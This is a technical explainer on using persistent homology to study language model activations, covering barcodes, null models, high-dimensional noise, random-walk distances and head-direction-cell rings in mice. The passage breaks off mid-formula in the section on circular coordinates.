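# Topological data analysis of language model representations

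## What topological data analysis measures and what interpretability claims need

Topological data analysis is a group of methods for describing the shape of a set of data points. Its main tool, persistent homology, counts the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in the data, and records the range of distances over which each exists. Over the past two decades, researchers have applied it to proteins, cancer data, natural images and brain recordings, and more recently to the internal activity of language models.

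Much of the interest in applying topological data analysis to language models goes back to a result from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons that fire at a hexagonal pattern of locations as an animal moves. *How high is 'high'?* (2025) recounts that Gardner and colleagues ran persistent homology on the joint activity of many grid cells and found one piece, two loops and one cavity, which are the counts for a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A standard model of grid-cell networks predicts that shape. A language model also has a large population of units, and researchers can read every one of them exactly, so the same calculation might show how the model organises what it represents. Whether it does depends on what the calculation measures and on what researchers mean when they report a circle or a torus inside a model.

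### Activations as points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. The list at one layer for one input is an activation. An activation with D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space, so the activations from many prompts form a point cloud. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, where D is 4,096.

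*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It runs 250 prompts per condition through a model and keeps the final token's activation at five evenly spaced layers, which gives a cloud of 250 points for each condition and layer. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the last token, on the grounds that its activation aggregates the model's information about the whole input. The shape of the cloud depends on the choice of prompts, token and layer. For example, 250 sentences about months might produce a ring that would not appear with 250 sentences from a newspaper.

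Interpretability researchers study what models represent and how they compute. They have mostly used tools that look for directions in activation space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of activations varies most. A linear probe predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A sparse autoencoder learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. All three fit the idea that a model represents a feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction.

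Fay and colleagues argue that tools such as PCA and probes can overlook nonlinear and global structure. For example, PCA will show a ring if it lies in the plane of the leading components, but a person then has to recognize it in the plot. A probe will find the ring if the researcher already knows which variable changes around it. Persistent homology can detect the ring without that alignment or knowledge of the variable. This argument is about description rather than prediction, since Fay and colleagues concede that linear probes also separate their two classes of input with high accuracy.

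### From points to a barcode

Taken literally, a finite set of points has no loops at all; it is just so many separate points. Persistent homology therefore builds a shape on top of them. Choose a distance threshold ε and join every pair of points no further apart than ε. Then fill in every triangle whose three corners are all joined, every tetrahedron whose four corners are all joined, and so on into higher dimensions. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at threshold ε. The construction uses only the table of distances between points, so the rule is the same in 4,096 dimensions as in two. (Some authors treat ε as a radius. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology*, join points at distance 2ε or less, which halves every number in a barcode.)

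Counting the holes in this complex is linear algebra. Call a point, an edge, a triangle and a tetrahedron blocks of dimension 0, 1, 2 and 3. The boundary map ∂ₚ sends each block of dimension p to the sum of its faces: an edge to its two endpoints, a triangle to its three sides. A closed path of edges has boundary zero, because every endpoint turns up twice and the arithmetic is modulo 2. Some closed paths are themselves the boundary of filled triangles, and those surround no hole. The pth Betti number counts the closed ones that are left over:

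βₚ = dim(kernel of ∂ₚ) − dim(image of ∂ₚ₊₁)

So β₀ is the number of pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops and β₂ the number of cavities.

| Shape | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Cavities (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line segment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface only) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Betti numbers are the same for a point, a segment and a disc. This limits their use for language models, because many of the structures researchers have proposed in these models are curves with two ends. Shapes that differ in topology can also have the same Betti numbers. A sphere with two separate circles attached has Betti numbers (1,2,1), as does a torus, and *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) warns that counting long bars does not show which of the two shapes the data have.

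If the threshold ε is too small, the complex contains only isolated points; if it is too large, everything joins into a single solid lump, and nobody knows the right value in advance. Persistent homology avoids the choice by using every value of ε. As ε grows, the complex only gains blocks, so each complex sits inside the next and a particular loop can be followed from one threshold to another. The loop is born at the value of ε where edges first close it and dies at the value where triangles fill it. A bar from birth to death records the range of ε over which the loop exists, and the collection of bars is the barcode. H0, H1 and H2 are the parts of the barcode for pieces, loops and cavities. Some papers present the same information as a persistence diagram, which plots each bar as a point with birth and death as its coordinates.

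### Twelve points on a circle

If twelve points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 30° apart and the straight-line distance between points k steps apart is 2 sin(15°k). The only possible distances are 0.518, 1, 1.414, 1.732, 1.932 and 2, so the complex can change only at those six values.

| Threshold ε | Which points it joins | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.518 | none | (12,0,0) |
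| 0.518 to 1 | neighbours | (1,1,0) |
| 1 to 1.414 | up to two steps apart | (1,1,0) |
| 1.414 to 1.732 | up to three steps | (1,1,0) |
| 1.732 to 1.932 | up to four steps | (1,0,3) |
| 1.932 to 2 | up to five steps | (1,0,0) |
| 2 and above | all | (1,0,0) |

At 0.518 the complex is a twelve-sided polygon with 12 points, 12 edges and no triangles. The boundary map on edges has rank 11, so β₀ = 12 − 11 = 1, and the edges contain 12 − 11 = 1 independent closed path, which no triangle fills. At threshold 1 there are 24 edges and 12 triangles, one for each run of three consecutive points. The edges now contain 24 − 11 = 13 independent closed paths and the triangles fill 12 of them, so one loop remains. It dies at √3 = 1.732, the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Any triangle containing the circle's centre has two corners at least 120° apart, so no smaller threshold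 can cover the centre.

The H1 barcode is therefore a single bar from 0.518 to 1.732, with length 1.214. H0 has twelve bars starting at 0, of which eleven end at 0.518 and one never ends.

A circle has no cavities, so the three between 1.732 and 1.932 are a by-product of the Vietoris–Rips rule. They follow from an exact formula that Adamaszek (2011), in *Clique complexes and graph powers*, proved for evenly spaced points. Twelve such points contain four equilateral triangles, and the number of cavities is one less than the number of triangles. The effect persists even when every point of the circle is included. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, showed that as the threshold grows, the complex takes the form of a circle, then a three-dimensional sphere, then a five-dimensional one, continuing through the odd dimensions until it shrinks to a point. For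 random points on a circle, Park (2026), in *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples*, worked out the exact probability of every possible form at every threshold. In a narrow range of thresholds just above a third of the circumference, a large sample may give a loop, no hole at all, or any number of cavities, each with positive probability. In the example, the spurious cavities last for 0.2 and the loop for 1.214, so the cavities do little harm. But a cavity in a barcode may not be a cavity in the data, which matters for anyone looking for a torus.

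Doubling every distance, as if the circle had radius 2, moves the loop's birth to 1.035 and its death to 3.464. The bar grows from 1.214 to 2.429, although the shape is the same. So if activations at a later layer are simply larger overall, every finite bar there is longer, and comparing raw bar lengths between layers will show a difference that has nothing to do with topology. The blog post *LLMs meet topology* proposes barcodes as a detector of unusual inputs and describes the signal as "coordinate-free and scale-invariant". Rotating the coordinates doesn't change a barcode, because it preserves distances, but rescaling does.

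Bobrowski and Skraba (2023), in *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, prefer the ratio of death to birth for this reason. In the example above, the ratio is 3.35 both before and after doubling. They describe a planar point cloud with three loops. Two have the same structure at different sizes, with bars from 0.2 to 0.675 and from 0.4 to 1.35. The third comes from a few outlying points, and its bar runs from 2 to 4. The outliers produce the longest bar, but its ratio is only 2, compared with 3.375 for each of the well-formed loops. The ratio can't be used for H0, because every H0 bar is born at zero.

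### What the stability theorem promises

Papers often justify persistent homology by saying that it is provably robust to noise. The theorem behind this compares two barcodes by their bottleneck distance. Pair up the bars of one with the bars of the other, allowing any bar to shrink to nothing at its midpoint instead of finding a partner, and note the largest shift of any endpoint; the bottleneck distance is the smallest value that the best pairing can achieve. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance does a similar job for the clouds themselves. It matches up their points and takes half of the largest resulting disagreement between pairwise distances, again for the best matching. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove for a very general class of spaces, finite clouds included, that

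bottleneck distance ≤ 2 × Gromov–Hausdorff distance.

Suppose each of the twelve points moves by at most 0.05. Distances between points then change by at most 0.1, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the original and moved sets is at most 0.05, and no endpoint of a matched bar shifts by more than 0.1. The loop survives, with a bar at least 1.014 long. New bars can appear, but none longer than 0.2. The three spurious cavities, whose bars are just under 0.2 long, could vanish.

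The guarantee applies when every point moves only slightly, so it does not protect against one badly placed point. If a thirteenth point is added at the centre of the circle, it joins to all the others at threshold 1, the triangles around it fill the disc, and the loop dies at 1 instead of 1.732. This single outlier shortens the loop's bar by 60 per cent. Slight noise in each coordinate can also add up to a large movement when there are thousands of coordinates. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, found that such noise can hide a circle completely.

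More importantly, stability describes how the barcode depends on the cloud. *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024) informally describes it as the property that spaces of similar shape and size have similar diagrams. This also holds for pure noise. If a random cloud happens to produce a long bar, small movements of the points will preserve that bar as well as they preserve the circle's, so the theorem does not establish that a long bar is meaningful.

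### Null models

Researchers in the field usually treat long bars as signal and short bars as noise. *Statistical Methods in Topological Data Analysis for Complex, High-Dimensional Data* (2016) points out that it is not always clear how long a bar must be to count as signal, and Otter and colleagues add that the widespread practice of treating short bars as noise is wrong in general.

A null model replaces the rule of thumb with a comparison between the real data's barcode and the barcodes of simulated data that lack the structure of interest. *Filtering through a topological lens* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which uses a statistic that is larger for signal than for noise. The p-value is the fraction of simulated noise data sets for which this statistic exceeds the value observed in the real data. For example, if the statistic is the length of the longest H1 bar, and 3 of 1,000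 simulated point clouds have a longer bar than the real one, p is 0.003.

The hard part of building a null model is choosing which structure in the data to remove. Shuffling each coordinate of a cloud of 250 activations independently across prompts preserves the spread of each coordinate but removes all relations between coordinates. Real activations have strongly correlated coordinates, so they may well differ from this null whether or not they contain a ring. A random Gaussian cloud with the same correlations as the data is a harder test because it preserves the cloud's overall stretch but removes any hole. With either null, a small p-value means only that the data differ from that null.

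Bobrowski and Skraba propose a test that doesn't need a tailored null. They transform each bar's ratio into ℓ = log log(death/birth) + B, where B is a constant that centres the values, and conjecture that for noise bars ℓ follows one fixed distribution (a left-skewed Gumbel) whatever produced the points. A bar's p-value is then exp(−exp(ℓ)), with a correction for the number of bars. The fit held in their tests on random samples from many surfaces, on speech and image data, and on a book's sentences turned into 384-dimensional vectors. This is good evidence, and the last case is close to language-model data. But it is still a conjecture, and they name points with very regular spacing, such as slightly disturbed grids, as an exception. Point clouds from a prompt template may have such spacing. One of the data sets in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, for example, has 99 prompts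 of the form "They are {age} years old", which differ only in the age.

Another option is a confidence set, a margin within which the true barcode should lie, say, 95 per cent of the time. Bars below a matching length count as noise. *Topological Data Analysis Approaches to Uncovering the Timing of Ring Structure Onset* explains that this method assumes the data are random samples from a fixed underlying shape. For a language model, it is not obvious what that shape would be, apart from whatever the chosen distribution of prompts produces.

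### Shape, manifold and circuit

Suppose a cloud of activations has one H1 bar far longer than any null model yields. Three different claims might follow, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

A **shape claim** is a claim that a population of activations has a certain topology, such as that of a circle. Supporting one requires a barcode with the right Betti numbers over a shared range of thresholds, a null model that preserves the uninteresting structure, and some evidence that the result holds for a different subsample or distance measure. A claim about a torus also requires H2, and preferably a test that goes beyond counting bars. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* computes only H0 and H1, as do Fay and colleagues. This is reasonable for comparing point clouds, but it can't support claims about spheres or tori.

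A **manifold claim** is that the shape is a feature manifold for a named variable, for example that the model represents the month by position around the circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains why models would represent variables this way. A model can represent a count from 1 to N as a curve with one intrinsic dimension, the count, that bends and ripples through a subspace of several dimensions. This uses far fewer than the N dimensions needed to give each value its own perpendicular direction, and it keeps the values distinct enough, which a single direction would not.

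Evidence for a manifold claim has to include labels, which a barcode does not contain. Randomly swapping the names of the months among the points leaves the barcode unchanged. The evidence must show that the order of points along the curve matches the order of the variable, and that the match holds for differently worded prompts that were not used to find the curve. For loops, a method related to persistent homology can assign each point an angle, its circular coordinate, which one can then check against the variable. Topology does not help with open curves. For example, the ages in Llama-3.1-8B lie along a line, which has the same Betti numbers, (1,0,0), as a shapeless blob. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* sensibly analyses such structures with labels and PCA.

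A **circuit claim** is that the model computes with the manifold, meaning that some components produce the curve and others use position along it to arrive at the output. Geometry alone cannot establish this. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives the clearest reason for doubt. It finds rings for the calendar in simple word embeddings, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur together. If how often two months co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the statistics have the symmetry of a circle, and so do the learned vectors. A word embedding has no layers in which a circuit could operate. A language model trained on the same sort of text could therefore have a ring of months whether or not later components use it, and the barcode would look the same in both cases.

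To tell these apart, one has to change the activation and observe the output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* does this along the curve. It fits PCA to the layer-19 activations for a variable such as temperature, with enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance. It sorts the labelled prompts into 5 to 10 bins, finds the centre of each bin, and places 5 to 10 evenly spaced steps between consecutive centres. It then takes a prompt from the middle of the range and adds the displacement for each step in turn to that prompt's activation. If the model relies on the manifold, its answers should pass through the corresponding values in order as the activation moves along the curve.

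A clean result from this intervention shows that behaviour depends on the activation's position along those components. But a push of the same size away from the curve, or straight across it, might have the same effect, in which case the effect would not depend on the curve itself. The intervention therefore needs its own control, much as a barcode needs a null model. A circuit claim also has to identify which parts of the model write the variable onto the curve, which parts read it, and how disabling them affects the task.

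## A noisy circle in fifty dimensions

Claims about the shape of a language model's representations depend on the barcode detecting a shape that occupies a few directions in a space of thousands. Damrich and colleagues tested this on one of the easiest cases. They spaced 1,000 points evenly around a circle of radius 1, placed the circle in a random plane of a d-dimensional space, and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. A correct barcode shows one loop. They raised d from 2 to 50 and σ from 0 to 0.35.

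They scored each barcode by the gap between its longest and second-longest H1 bars, divided by the longest. The score is near 1 when one loop stands out clearly and near 0 when none does. They gave a score of 0 to any barcode in which every bar's death was less than 1.25 times its birth.

In two dimensions, noise doesn't change the loop's birth but makes its death earlier, because some points fall in the middle of the circle and help to fill it. In 20 dimensions, more noise delays the birth. In 50 dimensions, births and deaths both rise with the noise until the true loop's bar can't be distinguished from the spurious ones, and the score reaches zero at σ of about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, Damrich and colleagues found no persistent loop in about 30 or more dimensions.

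This failure differs from the one that a single outlier at the circle's centre causes. Fifty outliers had a visible effect in two dimensions, but even 200 made little difference in 50 dimensions, where they scatter through a far larger volume and rarely land inside the circle. Distance-to-measure, a method that penalises isolated points, handled 200 outliers perfectly in two dimensions but didn't prevent this failure. In 50 dimensions it failed at σ of about 0.15, a lower σ than for ordinary distance, although this was partly due to the 1.25 rule.

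### Why the distances become alike

Suppose two points are a distance r apart before the noise. In each coordinate, the difference between their noise terms has variance 2σ², so

expected squared distance = r² + 2dσ².

The table gives the square root of this for σ = 0.25, first for near neighbours (r close to 0) and then for opposite points (r = 2).

| Dimensions d | Near neighbours | Opposite points | Difference |
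|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 1.94 | 2.78 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 0.70 |
| 4,096 | 22.63 | 22.72 | 0.09 |

The last row uses the width of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference shrinks as d grows, but the standard deviation of each distance stays at about σ, which is 0.25 here. In 50 dimensions, a random pair of opposite points is closer together than a random pair of neighbours about 4 per cent of the time. In 4,096 dimensions this happens about 40 per cent of the time, so the order in which the Vietoris–Rips complex gains its edges depends only weakly on the circle.

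The stability theorem does not help here because noise moves a typical point by σ√d, which is about 1.8 in 50 dimensions and 16 in 4,096, while the circle's radius is only 1.

The last row illustrates a risk but does not measure it, because real activations are not a circle plus equal noise in every direction. The scatter around a ring of months would come largely from other differences between the prompts, such as wording and topic, and it would be large in some directions and almost absent in others. If this scatter is unrelated to position on the ring and its variances add up to V, the expected squared distance is r² + 2V. The risk then depends on how large V is relative to the squared radius of the ring, not on the width of the model alone. V might be small for prompts from a single template but larger for a varied collection.

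Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues prove a more general result in *Curse of dimensionality on persistence diagrams* (2024). They take a fixed number of points whose true positions use only a few coordinates, add independent noise of equal variance to every coordinate, and let the dimension d grow without limit. The noise need not be Gaussian. The points then approach the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, in which all distances between corners are equal. The Vietoris–Rips complex of an exact regular simplex changes from isolated points to a filled-in simplex in one step, with no loops or cavities in between.

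For the noisy points, any births in H1 and above move towards infinity while the lengths of the bars stay bounded. The ratio of death to birth therefore tends to 1 for every bar, so the ratio that Bobrowski and Skraba prefer can't distinguish the true loop from noise. Even very weak noise has this effect if there are enough dimensions. Hiraoka and colleagues' numerical example has 500 points in a square of side 2, with noise of about 0.003 per coordinate. By the formula above, near neighbours in 10,000 dimensions are about 0.45 apart, roughly ten times their typical spacing in the clean data. However, the theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the dimension at which the method will fail for a particular point cloud.

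### Reducing the dimension first

One remedy is to discard most of the dimensions with PCA before computing the barcode. The circle has variance 0.5 along each of its plane's two directions, and at σ = 0.25 the noise has variance 0.0625 along every direction, so the first two components recover the plane well. Keeping only these components cuts the noise term from 6.25 to 0.25 and returns the distances to the values in the first row of the table. Gardner and colleagues similarly reduced their grid-cell recordings to six components.

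This works only if the shape lies in the directions of greatest variance and the researcher knows how many to keep. Damrich and colleagues found that keeping too many components brought back noise, while keeping too few removed part of the shape. With a suitable number of components, PCA did about as well as the best alternative they tested on the plain circle, but worse on two linked circles and on a circle pinched nearly into a figure eight. In a language model, the ring of interest may well vary less than the topic or length of the prompts. If so, the leading components would not capture it.

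Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised PCA, which also rescales the retained components to equal variance. Assuming Gaussian noise and a known number s of meaningful coordinates, they prove that the resulting persistence diagram stays within a bounded distance of the true one as d grows. In that limit, however, noise alone determines the leading components, and the expected squared distance between any two projected points is 2s, regardless of their original positions. The original geometry is lost, as Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge, so the bars stay at a reasonable scale but no longer describe the shape. Damrich and colleagues, working far from that limit with 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, saw no consistent benefit from the rescaling.

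### Distances on a neighbour graph

Damrich and colleagues instead recommend keeping all the dimensions and replacing the table of distances. They join two points if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, with k set to 15 or 100, and then measure distance within this graph. The method uses nearest neighbours because they can still be informative when distances in general have become similar.

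The length of the shortest path, the natural choice of distance, works poorly because one stray edge across the circle creates a shortcut. Damrich and colleagues instead base distances on many walks along randomly chosen edges. A walk seldom takes any particular stray edge, so one such edge has little effect on these distances.

**Effective resistance** starts from the average number of steps Hᵢⱼ that the walker needs to get from point i to point j. If nᵢ is the number of neighbours of point i, and N is the sum of these numbers over all points, the basic version is

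Rᵢⱼ = (Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ) / N.

This equals the electrical resistance between the two points if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. In a large graph, though, Rᵢⱼ comes close to 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ, which depends only on how many neighbours each point has. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a known correction,

Rᵢⱼ − 1/nᵢ − 1/nⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if the points are joined and 0 otherwise. Without the correction, the method failed at very low noise.

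**Diffusion distance** compares where two walkers, one starting at i and the other at j, are likely to be after t steps. It is small when i and j belong to the same densely connected region. The researcher has to choose t as well as k. Damrich and colleagues prove that corrected effective resistance combines the diffusion distances for all but the shortest times, so a researcher using it doesn't have to choose t.

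Researchers then run the usual Vietoris–Rips calculation on either table of distances. The births and deaths are no longer distances in activation space, so they don't give the size of a ring in that space.

### Results on known shapes and on cells

On the circle in 50 dimensions, both methods had near-perfect scores for σ up to about 0.3. The full benchmark compared ordinary distance with twelve alternatives on five shapes: the circle, the linked circles, the pinched circle, a sphere and a torus. The graph methods based on random walks performed best on every shape except the torus. They also passed a negative control by finding no persistent loop on the sphere.

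On the torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than ordinary distance. Diffusion distance did badly with eight or more steps, which smoothed away the loop around the tube, but matched the others with two. With 5,000 points, the random-walk methods again did best. Failing to find a torus may therefore only mean that there were too few points or that t, the number of diffusion steps, was too large.

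Damrich and colleagues report each method's best setting on each shape, which they could pick only because they knew the answer. This selection probably doesn't explain why their preferred methods did better. They tried two settings for effective resistance and four for diffusion distance, compared with 24 for distance-to-measure, and in a finer search most settings beat ordinary distance.

They also tried resampling, a common check on whether a loop is real, which repeats the calculation on resampled data and looks for loops that recur. With ordinary distance and σ above 0.1, the loop that recurred most strongly was never the true one, and some noise loops matched almost perfectly in one or two of the three resamples. With diffusion distance, the strongest match was always the true loop. Three resamples are very few, but the result suggests that resampling can't make up for a poor choice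 of distance.

Damrich and colleagues also tested the methods on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, all with known cycles, mostly cell division. The malaria set was the most demanding, with 1,787 parasite cells and 5,156 genes. The parasite has two cycles, one of replication inside red blood cells and one of transmission between its hosts. The barcode from correlation distance, the usual measure for these data, did not identify them correctly. Effective resistance and diffusion distance both found the two loops, with scores above 0.9. Across all six sets the random-walk methods scored higher than their competitors, although preprocessing had reduced several of the sets to 10 or 20 dimensions. A high score did not guarantee a correct loop, because some methods scored well on loops that looked biologically wrong when the researchers traced them through the cells.

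This is encouraging for work on activations, but Damrich and colleagues have no proof that random-walk distances overcome high-dimensional noise. In tests with up to 5,000 dimensions and σ between 0 and 0.35, these distances worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as ordinary distance before they failed too.

The graph also has to connect points all the way around the ring. If a data set has 20 prompts for each month and k is 15, each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours may all be about the same month as the prompt itself. The graph then splits into twelve separate pieces, one for each month, and no longer forms a ring.

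*Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) replaces the Vietoris–Rips complex with calculations that average smoothly over many points, which it describes as extremely robust to outliers and large perturbations. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of distance, graph or denoising step is often decisive. Any report of a barcode of activations therefore needs to describe these choices and, ideally, include results for alternative choices.

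### The cost of large clouds

The running time depends heavily on the number of points and hardly at all on the number of dimensions. A cloud of 250 points has about 2.6 million possible triangles and 159 million tetrahedra. For 1,000 points, the figures are 166 million and 41 billion.

Damrich and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the time needed to find loops grows as the sixth power of the number of points, and the time needed to find cavities grows as the ninth. In practice, finding the loops in 1,000 points on a circle took 12 seconds, and 2,000 points took 117 seconds. For 1,000 points on a sphere, finding loops took 1.3 seconds, but finding cavities took 78 minutes on average. This is one reason papers often stop at loops (H1) and evidence for a torus takes a long time to compute.

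With one activation per token at each layer, even a modest collection of text gives millions of points. Cao and Monod (2022), in *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets*, call the exact calculation "simply impossible" for very large data sets. Researchers, including those who study language models, therefore compute barcodes for subsamples.

*A Comparison Framework for Interleaved Persistence Modules* (2018) proves a limit on how much subsampling can change the bars. Suppose every point of the full cloud lies within δ of a kept point. If thresholds are distances between points, births and deaths come at most 2δ later in the subsample than in the full cloud, and only bars of length 2δ or less can appear or vanish.

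For example, keeping every hundredth of 1,200 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 leaves the twelve points used earlier, with δ = 0.261. The loop's birth moves from 0.005 to 0.518 while its death stays at 1.732, so the ratio of death to birth falls from about 330 to 3.35. The main loop survives, but if the cloud also contained a small loop of radius 0.3, its bar would be at most 0.52 long, and the subsample could lose it.

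High-dimensional noise makes this guarantee useless. In the 50-dimensional example, even a point's nearest neighbour is roughly 2 away, so 2δ is about 4, far more than the length of the true loop's bar.

Random subsampling tends to keep points from dense regions and miss sparse ones. *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach to Persistent Homology* (2024) notes that choosing representative points by clustering can still miss small loops, and that the right number of points to keep is hard to choose. *δ-core subsampling, strong collapses and TDA* (2025) instead removes points according to a topological criterion and reports generally better approximations. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis*, combine thinning with noise removal on a grid. Their guarantee covers stray points scattered evenly through space, but not noise in every coordinate.

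Another approach is to average over many subsamples. In *Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (2014), Chazal, Fasy and colleagues turn each barcode into a curve and average the curves. The average is robust to outliers but is a biased estimate of the curve for the full cloud. Cao and Monod average the persistence diagrams themselves and separate the error into a random part and a bias. Taking more subsamples reduces the random part, but the bias depends on the size of each subsample, so a thousand subsamples of 50 points won't reveal a loop that only shows up with 500.

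The timing of the thinning also matters for the neighbour graph. Random-walk distances need dense sampling, and computing them for the circle takes only 0.17 seconds, compared with 12 for the barcode. Damrich and colleagues suggest computing the distances on the full cloud and then subsampling the resulting table, but they leave this to future work.

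## Head direction cells and the ring

Recordings from head direction cells are real data whose shape theory had predicted. Each of these neurons fires most when the animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is. The cells' preferred directions cover the full 360°, so the joint activity of a few dozen cells indicates which way the animal is facing.

### Why theory predicts a ring

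The brain has to hold this signal steady while the head is still and update it when the head turns. In the mid-1990s, theorists proposed that it does so with a continuous attractor network, a type of model that *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In the model, the cells are arranged in a circle by preferred direction. Cells with similar preferences excite each other, cells with different preferences inhibit each other, and the strength of each connection depends only on the difference between the two directions. Activity then settles into a single bump of neighbouring cells. The bump can rest anywhere on the circle and stays there when the input stops. A signal encoding how fast the head is turning moves the bump around the circle.

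In fruit flies, the cells form a physical ring, and the review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* describes a bump of activity that shifts smoothly around it as the fly turns. Mammalian cells may not lie in order of preferred direction, so the ring has to be found in their activity. With N cells, each position of the bump corresponds to a point in N-dimensional space, and moving the bump through a full turn traces a closed curve, so the predicted Betti numbers are (1,1,0).

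Finding that curve in an awake animal would not confirm the attractor model, because the activity of any population of cells tuned to direction will trace a closed curve as the animal looks around, even if each cell only copies a signal from elsewhere. The model also predicts that the ring persists without sensory input, that activity pushed off the ring returns to it, and that equal turns of the head move the activity equal distances along it.

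### The ring in waking mice

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested these predictions in 2019 on recordings that Peyrache and colleagues had made from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus of seven mice while the mice foraged in an open box and while they slept. The sessions good enough for decoding had 9 to 50 neurons. Chaudhuri and colleagues included every recorded thalamic cell, whether or not it was tuned to direction.

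They counted each cell's spikes in one-second bins and took square roots, which makes quiet and busy cells vary by more similar amounts. Each second became one point, with one coordinate per cell. They reduced the points to ten dimensions with Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along a neighbour graph, and computed H0, H1 and H2. In a 31-minute recording of 22 cells from one mouse, a single H1 bar ran from about 16 to about 43, a death-to-birth ratio of 2.7. They found no sign of a torus in H2. The ring appeared in all seven mice, although PCA often failed to show it.

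To assign an angle to each moment, they fitted a closed curve with 12 corner points to the cloud. The angle was the distance along this curve to the point nearest the current activity, rescaled so that the full curve spans 360°. They used the measured head direction only afterwards, to choose the zero point and the direction of rotation, which the cloud does not determine.

The recovered angle followed the measured one closely, but the detailed comparisons cover only the three mice with a root-mean-square decoding error below 0.5 radians (29°). That selection depends on the measured direction. For comparison, *A Topological Deep Learning Framework for Neural Spike Decoding* (2022) reports average errors of 11.5° to 18° for four networks trained with the measured direction on one of the same sessions.

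The good match also supports the prediction about equal turns. Chaudhuri and colleagues assigned angles in proportion to distance along the curve, so the angles would have been distorted if some directions had taken up more of the ring than others.

In two of the three mice, the recovered angle explained the cells' firing significantly better than the measured direction did. (The recording from the third mouse had only ten cells.) In one recording, it accounted for about 94 per cent of the covariation between cells, compared with about 75 per cent for the measured direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues infer that the recovered angle is closer to the animal's internal sense of direction, which can differ from its true direction. This is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards the recovered angle because it is calculated from the same spikes it is used to explain.

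### The ring during sleep

In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when the mouse receives no directional information from its surroundings, the cloud formed a ring almost identical to the waking one. The brain must therefore generate the ring internally, although the recordings can't show whether the thalamus does this alone or with other regions. Activity that moved off the ring also tended to return to it, as the model predicts. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports a similar result in the postsubiculum, a cortical region with many head direction cells. An angle read from the ring there also drifted during REM sleep, while the cells kept their tuning to it.

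This drift resembled a random walk. In one mouse, the mean squared change in angle grew by 1.1 radians² per second, or about 27° over a fifth of a second. That was 20 to 50 times faster than a matched attractor model predicted with independent noise in each neuron. Independent noise mostly pushes activity off the ring, and the network then returns it to the ring. Chaudhuri and colleagues could reproduce the drift by adding noise to the input that normally signals head turns, because that input moves activity along the ring.

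In non-REM sleep, the long H1 bar disappeared. The cells' overall firing rate now rose and fell, and the cloud became a cone, with the angle running around it and the firing rate running from tip to rim. The waking ring sits at the rim, and the cone's surface fills it, so the shape has no loop. Chaudhuri and colleagues could still recover the direction from position around the cone in the two mice they analysed, so a barcode without a loop doesn't rule out a circular variable. In a language model, a second property that shrinks a ring towards its centre could hide the loop in the same way.

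### From a loop to an angle

Persistent homology detects a loop but doesn't give each point's position on it. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) showed how to assign those positions. Persistent cohomology gives the same barcode as persistent homology but describes each loop by numbers on edges instead of by a closed path.

1. **Choose a loop.** Pick a long H1 bar and a threshold at which its loop exists. The algorithm supplies a cocycle α for that loop, which assigns a number α(ab) to each directed edge from point a to point b. Going along an edge backwards reverses the sign. Around any filled triangle the numbers sum to zero, but around the chosen loop they do not.

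2. **Convert to whole numbers.** For technical reasons, the calculation uses arithmetic modulo a prime such as 47. Replace each result with the equivalent whole number closest to zero, so that 46 becomes −1, and check that the triangles still sum to zero. They almost always do. The numbers now count complete turns.

3. **Find the smoothest version.** The cocycle may place a whole turn on a few edges and nothing on the rest. To spread the turn out, give each point a a real number f(a), and choose these numbers to minimise

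   Σ (α(ab) + f(b) − f(a))²,

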